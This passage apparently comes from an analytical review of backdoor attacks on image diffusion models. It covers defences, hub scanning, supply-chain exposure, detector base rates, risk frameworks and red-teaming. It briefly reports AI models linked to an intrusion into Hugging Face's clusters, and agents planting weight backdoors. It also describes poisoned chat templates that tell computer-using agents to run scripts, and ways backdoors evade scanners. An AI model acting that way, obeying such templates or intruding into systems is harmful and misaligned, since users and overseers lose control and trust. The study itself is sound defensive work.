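They also conclude that data poisoning in the style of BadNets is less effective in practice, because Pan and colleagues' attack succeeded only 34 percent of the time with realistic captions. But that model's images matched even clean prompts only 19 percent of the time and had an FID of 105. Fine-tuning on a small collection with very simple captions may have ruined the model for general use, even without poisoned data. Fine-tuning another model on clean versions of the same images would have shown whether this was the case.

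The benchmark tests Elijah and TERD on noise triggers. On text triggers, it tests T2IShield and the prompt changes proposed by Chew and colleagues. It scores each model's attack success and utility in the same way before and after the defence. This would show when a defence damages the images more than it weakens the backdoor, as VillanDiffusion's version of clipping does.

However, Lin and colleagues only rerun published attacks in the benchmark, so the attacker cannot study a defence and respond to it, as Chou and colleagues did with clipping. Good results would therefore show that a defence works against known attacks, but it would probably do worse against an attacker who has read about it. The models are also old. All of the noise attacks use a small DDPM, and the prompt attacks use Stable Diffusion 1.5, so attacks or defences may rank differently on a model with several text encoders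 or a transformer denoiser.

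## What has been observed in models that people download and use

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker circulating an image generator with a backdoor in its weights. Researchers planted all the backdoors described so far.

A lack of reports is only weak evidence that no backdoored diffusion models are in circulation. If a backdoor has a rare trigger, ordinary users are unlikely to set it off, so they have nothing to report. Someone who did set it off by accident would probably take the result for an ordinary mistake, since image generators often draw things nobody asked for. Few people are looking for backdoors, and researchers have mostly tested their detectors on models they backdoored themselves.

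The sharing platforms could easily miss a backdoor too. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen and colleagues tested their own poisoned LoRAs on Civitai and a similar hub, Liblib. The attacks worked almost every time, and neither platform detected them. The team reported the weakness to both. The test doesn't show whether anyone else has uploaded such a LoRA.

### How models reach their users

Most image models go through several developers before they reach a user. A company publishes a base model, and other people fine-tune it and publish the results as LoRAs or new checkpoints (complete sets of weights). The text encoder is usually distributed with the rest of the model. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that a package for the *diffusers* library keeps each component's weights in a separate folder. An attacker could therefore replace only the text encoder.

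*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counts 232,164 items published on Civitai between November 2022 and January 2025, of which 94 percent were add-ons and 4 percent were complete checkpoints. That total is far smaller than the number of LoRAs reportedly trained on Civitai in a single month, so people probably don't share most of the LoRAs they train there.

Download counts vary widely. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "celebrity", which together had 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each. Chen and colleagues report that the most popular LoRAs often reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads. An attacker would want a poisoned LoRA to be that popular, and Chen and colleagues describe a way to achieve this by imitating a popular paid LoRA and giving the poisoned copy away for free.

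Many people also download models made openly for harmful purposes. *Monet* (2026) counts 10,678 of them on Civitai and 8,318 on another hub, CivArchive. Across all the hubs in the study, such models averaged 8,801 downloads each, so people who only want forbidden images already have an easier way to get them than a backdoor. The study also found that many of these models suddenly moved from Civitai to CivArchive, so a backdoored model may stay in circulation after a hub removes it.

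Reuse spreads a model further than its download count suggests. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found sprawling lines of fine-tuned descendants. A backdoor in a parent model could pass to many of its descendants. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor still worked after more than five rounds of merging with other models. If someone found a backdoor in a popular model, a family tree would help warn users of its descendants, but only where the uploaders had named the parent.

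The base models people use differ between hubs. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 image LoRAs on a large unnamed platform and found that 69 percent were for FLUX and only 4 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most of the laboratory attacks used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, so they are a good match for only some of the LoRAs in circulation.

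Users can check that a download is the file its publisher released. Pin-Yu Chen, one of the researchers behind BadDiffusion, recommended this check in comments to VentureBeat but said that many developers don't do it. The check would reveal tampering after release, but not a backdoor that the publisher had put in.

### What the hubs scan for

A downloaded model can have a backdoor in its weights, which changes the images it generates, or come with malicious code, which can take over the computer. Backdoored weights are only numbers, as harmless weights are, so scanners are much better suited to finding malicious code, which contains instructions that a harmless model doesn't need.

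Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. Its *Pickle Scanning* describes a second check for pickle files, a common format that can contain instructions that run when someone opens the file. The scanner lists the outside functions that the file calls and highlights suspicious ones, but Hugging Face warns that this is "not 100% foolproof". Hugging Face also displays scan results from two outside companies. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, and Protect AI's looks for pickle, Keras and other exploits. Civitai also offers an antivirus scan of model files, according to its developer documentation for *ModelClamScan*.

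Going by their descriptions, none of these scans examines what a model has learned. Some commercial scanners may do so, since a sample report in Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models* has a heading for "Backdoor Threats", although nothing is listed under it.

A newer file format, safetensors, avoids the problem with pickle by storing the weights without executable code. At least nine in ten of the LoRAs in Africa and colleagues' survey used it. The format protects the user's computer, but a safetensors file can still contain a backdoored LoRA.

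### Malicious code in model packages

The *diffusers* library, which many programs use to load image generators, has about 7 million downloads a month. Some model packages need their own code, which the library is supposed to run only with the user's approval. In July 2026, Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran disclosed three flaws that let a malicious package bypass this safeguard.

All three flaws arose because the library checked the package in one step and loaded it in another. In the first, the loader would run a file that the check had not recognised as code. In the second, the library fetched and checked the package's settings, then fetched the rest of the package. An attacker who changed the package between the two fetches, a window of about 0.3 seconds, could add code after the check. This would rarely work on a particular victim, but an attacker who repeated it with a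 popular package would reach some of the people downloading it. The third flaw, which someone else had reported, let a user load code from a second package or a local copy without a proper check.

With at least one of these flaws, the package could still load a fully working image generator, so the victim would see nothing wrong, as with a backdoor in the weights. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 of the library, about three months before the public disclosure. Updating the library protects a user against every package that exploits these flaws, but has no effect on a backdoor in the weights.

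Zaban and Shani found these flaws in the laboratory, but attackers have put malicious files on Hugging Face. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the platform on 26 November 2026, which found five malicious ones with a total of 2,428 downloads. All five were language models in GGUF, a format that people use to run such models on their own computers. Two contained a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote access. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but a copy of one was still available on another platform, Ollama.

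The other three models came close to being backdoored. A language model's file includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the user's messages before the model receives them. In these three files, a trigger phrase made the template add a hidden instruction for AI agents that can use a computer to download and run a script. The attack had a trigger and a target, but it left the weights unaltered, so a user could remove it by replacing the template. Scanners can also miss this kind of tampering. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* reports that the company's own poisoned templates passed every automated scan on Hugging Face.

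These cases show that attackers publish harmful models on the hubs and that people download them, as the threat models in the backdoor literature assume. They don't show that attackers train backdoors into image generators. An attacker can do more damage with less work by running code on a victim's computer than by training a backdoor.

An attacker who broke into a model hub could alter models that people already trust. In July 2026, an intruder reached several of Hugging Face's internal computer clusters. OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible and that it had reduced their safeguards for an evaluation. Zaban and Shani report that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to any public models.

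### What large surveys can find

The closest thing to a search for backdoored image add-ons is Africa and colleagues' survey for the UK AI Security Institute. Of the 63,288 LoRAs, 13,224 came with detailed records of their training. The researchers looked for training choices that would suit a backdoor:

| Training choice | Share of LoRAs with detailed records |
|---|---|
| Training the text encoder | 49.5% |
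| Rare trigger word | 12.4% |
| Rare trigger word on a minority of images | 1.9% |
| Extra images to preserve normal behaviour | 1.6% |
| Rare trigger word and extra images | 0.2% (22 LoRAs) |

The 22 LoRAs in the last row are not confirmed backdoors. Ordinary personalisation with DreamBooth uses the same combination. Rare trigger words are also normal on Civitai, where *What Lurks Within?* found that many advertised triggers aren't English words. The survey could also have missed real backdoors, because an attacker can delete or falsify the training record. It would miss a MasqLoRA backdoor even if the record were accurate, because MasqLoRA uses a common adjective as its trigger.

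Africa and colleagues therefore developed a way to examine the weights themselves. Their aim was to find LoRAs made for generating child sexual abuse material without generating any images, which could be illegal. In a simplified model, a LoRA changes a weight matrix by

ΔW = γ w aᵀ

so that an input x adds γ(aᵀx) w to the layer's output. Here a is the cue that activates the change, w is the content it adds, and γ is its strength. Choosing another trigger changes a, but the LoRA still needs much the same w to draw the same subject. The method extracts w from the weights and ignores a, so it doesn't need to know the trigger.

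The researchers tested the method only on harmless LoRAs. It distinguished those trained on the faces of children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 99 percent, and seven broader kinds of subject with an AUROC of 98 percent. When they hid the subject behind a trigger, they could still partly recover it. A hidden subject would probably be harder to detect in a LoRA that also has a popular harmless function, because the method reads only the strongest change in each layer, which might belong to the harmless function. The defender also has to decide in advance which subject to look for, so the method is better suited to enforcing a hub's ban on one kind of image than to finding backdoors with unknown targets.

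*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a different problem, leaks between users of the same service, and produced much firmer results. A server often processes several people's requests together in a batch, and nothing in one request should affect the answer to another. The team, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, showed that an attacker could alter a model's structure to steal or change other users' answers. They then built a program that labels each user's data and follows the labels through every operation in the model. If one user's answer ends up with another user's label, the model may leak data between users.

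They applied the program to 1,680 model files from 519 repositories on Hugging Face. It proved that 361 of the files were free of such leaks, at least for the input sizes tested, and found leaks in 269. It could do neither for the other 1,050. The leaks were unintended and came from rounding numbers to save memory. The software rounded each number to one of 256 levels between the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If one user's values lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart, but a value of 10 in another user's request would widen the gap to about 0.04 and slightly change the first user's answer. Küchler and colleagues think this leak may be difficult to exploit. *Quantamination*, a later paper on the same problem, found that at least four of the most popular machine learning frameworks can be set up in a way that causes it.

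The survey worked because the researchers could define a leak exactly and look for it in the model's structure without knowing a trigger. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes. The same program would not find the backdoors in this literature, since a backdoored image generator usually has the same structure as a clean one and different weights.

Detectors for learned backdoors give a statistical answer instead, so they can produce many false alarms on a large hub. Civitai had about 218,000 add-ons in early 2025. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 percent would flag about 2,200 of them even if all were clean. If ten were backdoored and the detector caught them all, somebody would still have to investigate every flagged add-on to find those ten.

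### The same supply chain for coding agents

Developers of coding agents, which write and run software, also build on other people's datasets and checkpoints. In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers explained in *Trained to betray* that poisoned versions of these can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's computer (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026).

An image generator's weights can only produce an image, so it makes sense to separate a backdoor in the weights from malicious code in the package. This distinction does not hold for coding agents, because a backdoored agent can compromise the computer by writing and running malicious code itself, even if its package contains no suspicious code.

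Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could be enough to plant a backdoor that turns a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. It also reports that the most advanced AI agents can detect such edits by looking for anomalies in the weights. A similar search might work on an image generator that someone has edited directly, as in EvilEdit, especially if the defender has the original weights for comparison. It would probably be harder with a LoRA, because a LoRA consists entirely of changes to the weights.

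## What the results contribute to a risk assessment

At the end of the VillanDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues say that their experiments provide "the first holistic risk analysis" of diffusion models. They use "holistic" to mean broad technical coverage. They sort diffusion models by noise schedule, sampler and whether the model takes a prompt, and attack examples of each kind. They place the triggers in the starting noise, a damaged picture or a caption.

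Chou and colleagues argue that earlier studies covered only basic models and samplers, which could lead people to underestimate the risk. VillanDiffusion covered a wider range and showed that neither a fast sampler nor clipping reliably removes the danger. Someone who had read only the BadDiffusion paper might have concluded that either one does.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. For a holistic analysis, an assessor also needs to know how many people are exposed, which safeguards already exist, and how the danger compares with others that need attention. The VillanDiffusion paper describes an attacker and lists some possible harms, but it doesn't estimate how often such attacks would happen or how much damage they would do. It is therefore a holistic study of where an attack can work, and one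 input to a risk analysis.

The paper's demonstration is useful because nobody can estimate how likely an attack is until someone has shown that it is possible. But it doesn't show that the risk is high. NIST points out that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that the risk is high or low.

Backdoors are one of many threats to diffusion models. Wei and colleagues sort these threats into privacy, robustness, safety, fairness, copyright and truthfulness, placing backdoors under safety with jailbreaks. Several of the threats can lead to the same result. For example, a model may produce biased images because of a backdoor or because of bias in its ordinary training data, which doesn't require an attacker. Someone who wants fewer biased images should compare the two causes before spending money on backdoor detection.

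### Standards, benchmarks and laws

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. It is voluntary, dates from January 2023 and is under revision. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. For a firm that uses downloaded image models, these could mean the following:

- **Govern:** decide who may install a model and who answers for it.
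- **Map:** list where the models and add-ons come from and who could supply a trigger.
- **Measure:** test them.
- **Manage:** decide what to do with a suspicious one.

Backdoor research mostly helps organisations measure risk. NIST's framework doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, which each organisation has to decide for itself. NIST also warns that the developer of a third-party component may measure risk differently from the firm that uses it, and may not disclose its methods. This is especially a problem with LoRAs, because the developer may be an anonymous hobbyist who hasn't measured the risk at all.

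In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. An attacker could plausibly use a backdoor to make a model produce propaganda or biased portrayals, so organisations using the revised version may have to add these harms to their assessments themselves.

NIST's survey of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), is more specific. It sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, which can be to disrupt a system, make it produce the wrong output, extract private information or get around restrictions on its use. A backdoor that puts a logo in a stranger's picture makes the system produce the wrong output, and the stranger is the victim. An attacker who uses a backdoor to obtain a forbidden image from a filtered service is getting around a restriction, and is also the service's user.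 An assessor should estimate these two risks separately.

NIST considers poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs control over training. It lists three documented cases:

- Users of Twitter corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016.
- Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter.
- Someone submitted altered ransomware samples so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify that ransomware.

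The third case comes from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the non-profit organisation MITRE maintains.

All three systems kept learning from new data after their release, which gave the attackers a way to poison them. A downloaded image generator normally doesn't keep learning, so these cases are a poor guide to how often attackers would backdoor one. NIST's reason for calling poisoning difficult is also weaker for add-ons, because anyone can train a LoRA and upload it.

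*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM), a 2023 benchmark, scores models on 12 aspects, including image quality, bias, toxicity and robustness. None of these covers tampering with the weights or training data, and the robustness tests use harmless changes to the prompt, such as spelling mistakes. A backdoored model with a rare trigger could get normal scores on all 12, because the test prompts wouldn't contain the trigger.

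Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate measures against data poisoning and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components). High-risk uses include hiring, education and law enforcement, so this duty doesn't normally apply to an image generator. It could matter to a developer who trains a high-risk system on pictures from a backdoored generator. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

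Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk also have duties that include adversarial testing and cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025 to developers of very large models, but not to people who share LoRAs.

### Which evidence informs which part

A simple formula shows what an assessor would need to know:

expected harm = (chance that someone adopts a backdoored model) × (number of triggered images that get past the safeguards) × (average harm per image)

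The literature provides very uneven evidence for the parts of this formula.

| Part of the assessment | Main evidence | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Derivations and attack experiments | Strong for older open models, thinner for newer ones |
| Cost to the attacker | Reported time, hardware, data and fees | Good for planting the backdoor, poor for spreading it |
| Exposure | Download counts and surveys of hubs | Partial, with little on how often people would type a trigger |
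| Residual risk | Defence experiments | Good for known attacks, weak for attackers who adapt |
| Likelihood | Reports of incidents | Almost none |
| Severity | Lists of possible targets | Mostly argument, with few measurements of harm |

The attack experiments are most useful for assessing whether an attack is feasible and what resources it requires. For example, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues records how long each attack takes and how much poisoned data it needs, but does not measure likelihood.

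The newest evidence on cost comes from vision-language models, a related kind of model that takes images as input and produces text. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to plant backdoors in five small vision-language models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 and edited the weights directly, without training. Seven of the eight attempts succeeded, each costing between about $10 and $29 in fees, and Anthropic's safety filter stopped the other.

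Three of the five models screen images for unsafe content. When unsafe images contained the trigger, which is practically invisible to people, the backdoored versions rated them as safe 93 to 100 percent of the time. Their accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most two percentage points.

Backdooring an image generator already cost little, so the agents mainly reduce the expertise an attacker needs. They work out which weights to change. Dabholkar and colleagues gave the agents tools, detailed instructions and a server that scored each attempt, so their claim that planting a backdoor is possible by simply "asking an agent to do it" leaves out some of their own work. Other people could reuse that setup, however. The study didn't test diffusion models, but EvilEdit shows that editing weights directly can backdoor them too, so a similar result seems plausible.

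The fees also cover only planting the backdoor. The attacker still has to make the model attractive, publish it and get people to choose it over the alternatives, and the experiments don't measure what that costs.

**Exposure.** Download counts give a rough idea of how many people use a model, but the number of triggered images depends mostly on how often people type the trigger. Suppose people generate a million images with a backdoored LoRA, one prompt in 500 contains the trigger adjective, and the trigger nearly always works, as MasqLoRA's did. The LoRA would produce about 2,000 triggered images. If the trigger were an odd character that only the attacker types, the same million images would probably include none, even if it worked just as reliably. An assessor therefore needs to know how often people type particular words, which a service could measure from its own logs.

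NIST defines **residual risk** as the risk that remains after treatment. Defence experiments measure how many backdoors get past a detector, but only for the attacks tested. SET, for example, worked well on three attacks and poorly on two others. An assessor who quotes one accuracy figure therefore assumes that the attacker will use a method the detector handles well.

NIST also cites a theoretical result that a backdoor can't be distinguished from the natural features of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. A negative result from a detector can therefore lower the estimated probability of a backdoor, but it can't prove that the model is clean.

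Dabholkar and colleagues report better results with an AI agent as the auditor. It examined the weights without running the models, and flagged all seven backdoored models and no clean ones. This is promising, but the sample is small. An auditor that catches only 65 percent of backdoors would still catch all seven about one time in 20. The attacking agents were also told to preserve normal behaviour and keep the trigger hard to see, but they were not told to hide their edits from someone who examined the weights. An attacker who expected an audit would probably try to hide them.

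A firm can also limit the damage from backdoors it fails to detect. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that harmful output does less damage. With an image generator, this could mean checking images before publishing them and not letting outsiders supply the starting noise. The image checker also needs protection, since *TrojanMaxxing* shows that a checker can contain a backdoor.

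**Likelihood.** There is almost no evidence on how often attackers plant backdoors in image generators. The lack of confirmed cases could mean that few attackers try or that nobody has noticed the backdoors. Attacks that need fewer resources make an attempt more likely only if a lack of resources was holding attackers back.

### A hypothetical screening example

Suppose a firm screens add-ons before its designers use them, and one in 1,000 contains a backdoor. The firm's detector catches 90 percent of the backdoored add-ons and wrongly flags 5 percent of the clean ones. These numbers are invented, but the detector's two rates are within the range that researchers report.

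Out of 100,000 add-ons, 100 are backdoored and 99,900 are clean:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged add-ons, or about 1.8 percent, are backdoored. About 1 in 9,500 of the add-ons that pass still contains a backdoor.

The result is easier to generalise with odds, the ratio of backdoored add-ons to clean ones. A flag multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18, and a pass divides them by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. These two factors are all the detector contributes. The odds after the test also depend on the odds before it, which come from the base rate, the share of add-ons that are backdoored. The next table changes only the base rate.

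| Base rate | Flagged add-ons that are backdoored | Passed add-ons that are backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1 in 87 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 1 in 95,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.018% | 1 in 950,000 |

The detector could be worth its price or a waste of money, depending on how common backdoors are. If 1 in 100 add-ons had a backdoor, the firm would investigate between six and seven flagged add-ons for each backdoor it found. If 1 in 100,000 had one, it would investigate more than 5,500.

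The detector's accuracy matters less than the base rate. Suppose the attacker uses a new method that the detector always misses, while the false alarm rate stays the same. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 950 of the add-ons that pass would be backdoored, instead of 1 in 9,500. Even this worst case makes the remaining risk only ten times as high, whereas the plausible base rates in the table differ by a factor of 10,000.

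A second test could reduce the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 24 percent of the add-ons that failed both tests would be backdoored. But if the firm acted only on add-ons that failed both, it would catch only 81 percent of the backdoors. The two tests would probably also share some mistakes, because many detectors rely on similar side effects and miss the same attacks.

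The firm might also reject every flagged add-on without investigating. It would lose 5 percent of the clean ones, which matters little if there are plenty of similar add-ons to choose from. A hub could reasonably use the same detector differently, because removing 5 percent of its clean uploads would anger many users.

A survey could narrow the range of possible base rates. If researchers ran this detector on about 3,300 randomly chosen add-ons, investigated every flag and found no backdoors, they could be 95 percent confident that the base rate was below 1 in 1,000. They would have to investigate about 165 false alarms. This seems feasible, since Africa and colleagues have already surveyed many more LoRAs than that for other purposes. The result would depend on the detector catching 90 percent of the backdoors that attackers use, which nobody can check without examples of those backdoors.

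A survey of files would still not measure the risk to users, because some files have far more downloads than others. A single backdoored LoRA with a million downloads could affect more people than a thousand with few downloads each. The survey should therefore also sample add-ons in proportion to their downloads.

### How much harm each target could do

Most experiments use harmless targets such as a cat or a hat, so their success rates don't measure severity. The next table roughly compares four more serious possibilities.

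| Target | Harm per triggered image | Who is harmed | Would checking the image help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | Small | Users and viewers | Sometimes, if the checker compares several images |
| Biased portrayal | Small, but it adds up | The group portrayed | Rarely, because each image looks normal |
| Illegal imagery | Severe | People depicted, and users who didn't ask for it | Often |
| Poisoned training data | Depends on the later model | Users of the later model and people it affects | Depends on what the backdoor changes |

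A logo inserted by a backdoor is mostly a nuisance, though it could embarrass a firm that publishes a picture containing a competitor's brand. An attacker would want a common trigger to reach many people, but the total harm could still be low because each picture does little harm.

A biased portrayal is harder to assess. Suppose a backdoor makes every picture of a criminal show the same ethnic group whenever the prompt mentions a certain city. Each picture would look plausible, so a user who generated only one would have no reason to complain. The harm comes from thousands of such pictures and falls largely on people who never used the model, so an assessment based on user complaints would miss them. NIST warns that the people harmed by a system are not always its direct users.

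Illegal imagery does the most harm per image, but whom it harms depends on who activates the trigger. If the attacker activates it, the harm is much the same as from any other model that generates such images. An unsuspecting user who activates it may be distressed and worry about legal trouble. They are also likely to report the model, so a backdoor with a common trigger probably wouldn't stay secret for long.

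Poisoned training data could do the most damage, but only after several further steps. Chou and colleagues warn that datasets made with a backdoored model could harm later models. They also mention that people use diffusion models for object detection and reinforcement learning, where a mistake could have worse consequences than a flawed image.

A developer might generate a million labelled pictures to train an object detector. If 1 percent of the prompts contained a trigger that reliably swapped one object for another, about 10,000 pictures would have the wrong label. These errors would cause harm only if the developer missed them, the detector learned from them, and somebody relied on the result. Jang and colleagues tested part of such a chain and found that a logo spread from one model's images to a second model. They didn't test whether a backdoor in an image generator could cause a dangerous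 mistake in another system.

A backdoor can also cause harm beyond its intended target by damaging images generated from related prompts that don't contain the trigger, as Chen and Zhu found with black-and-white pictures. An assessment that counts only triggered images would miss this harm, which requires no further action by the attacker.

### When a backdoor is worth more than an open model

An attacker can also openly fine-tune a model for the same purpose, which is simpler because the attacker doesn't have to worry about triggers, samplers or detectors. A backdoor adds to the risk only when it lets someone do harm that an openly fine-tuned model would not.

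A backdoor adds very little for someone who just wants forbidden images, because they can download an openly harmful model. It is more useful to an attacker who wants to get such images from a service that filters prompts, but the attacker must first get the service to adopt the backdoored model.

A backdoor is more useful to someone who wants other people to generate the images. An advertiser or propagandist could make pictures with an open model and post them, but anyone could find out which account they came from. With a backdoor, unsuspecting users publish the pictures as their own work. Viewers may trust these pictures more, and the attacker is harder to trace. Whether this is worth the effort depends on the price of ordinary advertising and fake accounts, which the backdoor literature doesn't cover.

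Hiding the behaviour also helps the attacker when the victim tests models before choosing one. A firm that measured bias with a few hundred general prompts might reject an openly biased model but would probably accept one that was biased only when the prompt mentioned a particular city. The attacker benefits most when the test is public, because they can make sure the trigger isn't in it.

An open model is no use to an attacker who wants to make someone else responsible for the output. In the copyright attack by Wang and colleagues, for example, the infringing picture has to come from the developer's own model. A competitor could use a similar method to make a rival's image service produce something offensive in public, and a single image might be enough to harm the rival.

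## Attack research or red-teaming

Chou and colleagues present VillanDiffusion as an attack but also call it "a red-teaming tool" for discovering and assessing risks. In their earlier paper on BadDiffusion, they acknowledge that others might misuse their findings but expect their "red-teaming efforts" to speed up the development of more robust diffusion models.

The claim about VillanDiffusion is weaker than the one about BadDiffusion. A framework can be useful to a red team even if the paper that introduces it isn't red-teaming. For example, a firm could use the VillanDiffusion code to plant a backdoor in its own copy of a model and test whether its checks detect the backdoor. Calling the BadDiffusion experiments red-teaming implies that the researchers were already doing a red team's job.

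### What the term normally means

In cybersecurity, "red team" has a fairly narrow official meaning. NIST defines it in its online glossary as a group "authorized and organized" to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. The group tries to improve the organisation's security by showing what an attack would do and which defences work.

NIST's official definition of *artificial intelligence red-teaming* is looser. It describes a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, "often" in a controlled environment and together with the developers. Because of the word "often", an outsider who works without the developers' help could still qualify. The same wording appeared in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

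Researchers use the term even more loosely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 104 papers on red-teaming and closely related work such as jailbreaking. It placed 28 of them in a group called targeted attacks, which includes poisoning a model's training data. By that usage, backdoor research counts as red-teaming.

Feffer and colleagues consider this breadth a problem. They found no agreement on who should do the testing, what the attacker can do or what should happen afterwards. They also studied six red-teaming exercises, most of them by companies, and each revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led the developer to withhold the model. They warn that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

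The standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a common specification that would define the terms and set out methods for AI red-teaming, which may eventually settle some of this. It was still under development in January 2026, according to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) by SGS, a testing and certification company.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team works. The team starts with a harm that a product could cause and works backwards to how an attacker could cause it. It usually tests the whole product, including the filters and databases around the model. It only identifies the risks and leaves the product's own team to fix them. In one operation, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused written requests for illegal content but often complied when the red team put the instructions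 inside an image.

A similar operation for backdoors might start with a website that repairs old photographs. The red team would work out which target image would do the most harm, try to get a backdoored model past the website's checks, and report the result to the people who run those checks.

### The case for calling it red-teaming

A backdoored model looks safe until somebody tests it with the trigger. In BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues had to build a backdoored model to show that a good quality score is not enough reason to accept a downloaded image generator. A company's red team would also have to build one to find out whether the staff would accept it.

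On this view, the system under test is the whole practice of downloading a model, scoring its images and trusting it. The weak point is the quality check, which the BadDiffusion experiments test directly. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports a similarly broad reading. It argues that AI red-teaming should return to its origins in security because attackers can hack models like any other software.

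Backdoor research also addresses poisoning, which companies worry about. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most research on attacks concerns evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to fool a normally trained model. Practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft.

Without published attacks, the developers of detectors such as Diff-Cleanse would have had little to test them on. VillanDiffusion also cast doubt on clipping as a defence, and it is better for defenders to learn of such a weakness from researchers than from an attacker. Pin-Yu Chen, who worked on both BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, told VentureBeat that attack and defence are "a cat-and-mouse game" and that defences without a proof behind them may not be reliable enough. If so, researchers need to keep testing those defences with attacks.

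### The case against

A red team normally looks for weaknesses in something that already exists. Google's image generators had no known backdoor until Chou and colleagues planted one in their own copies, so the experiments gave Google nothing to fix. A model hub could act on the findings by scanning for backdoors, but neither paper's main text mentions an attempt to warn a hub. A company's red team would also normally give the product team time to fix a problem before telling anyone else, whereas both papers link to working code that attackers can get as easily as defenders.

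The user in the BadDiffusion paper is also hypothetical, and Chou and colleagues chose the check that their attack had to pass. A real firm might check who published the model, compare it with the original or screen the finished images, and a red team would have to get past whatever checks the firm actually used.

Other researchers object that many attack papers assume too much. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in published attacks. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10 and 30 percent of the training data. Fewer than 11 percent of the practitioners drew that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. A workshop report, *Adversarial Machine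 Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), similarly finds that research concentrates on a few kinds of attack that may not be plausible in practice.

This criticism applies strongly to attackers who can only supply data, but mostly not to BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, where the attacker trains the whole model. Grosse and colleagues' own survey supports the scenario in which victims download a backdoored model, since 48 percent of the practitioners said they fine-tune models from third parties and only 24 percent said they use none. But the survey covered all kinds of AI, and many of those models may come from well-known companies rather than unknown sources. The less realistic assumption in the two papers is that the attacker can add a trigger to the starting noise in someone else's software.

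Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones, and they recommend that red teams try the simple ones first because real attackers are more likely to use them. For example, someone who wants a forbidden image from a commercial service would probably try a jailbreak before training a backdoor.

### Whether to publish attacks

Most researchers in the field favour publishing their attacks. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) argues that the benefits far outweigh the danger, and its code is public. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends that every paper on a backdoor attack or defence provide its code. About 80 percent of the papers it covers already do. Published code makes it easier to check results and compare methods, which would help in research on diffusion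 models, where reruns of the same attack have given quite different success rates.

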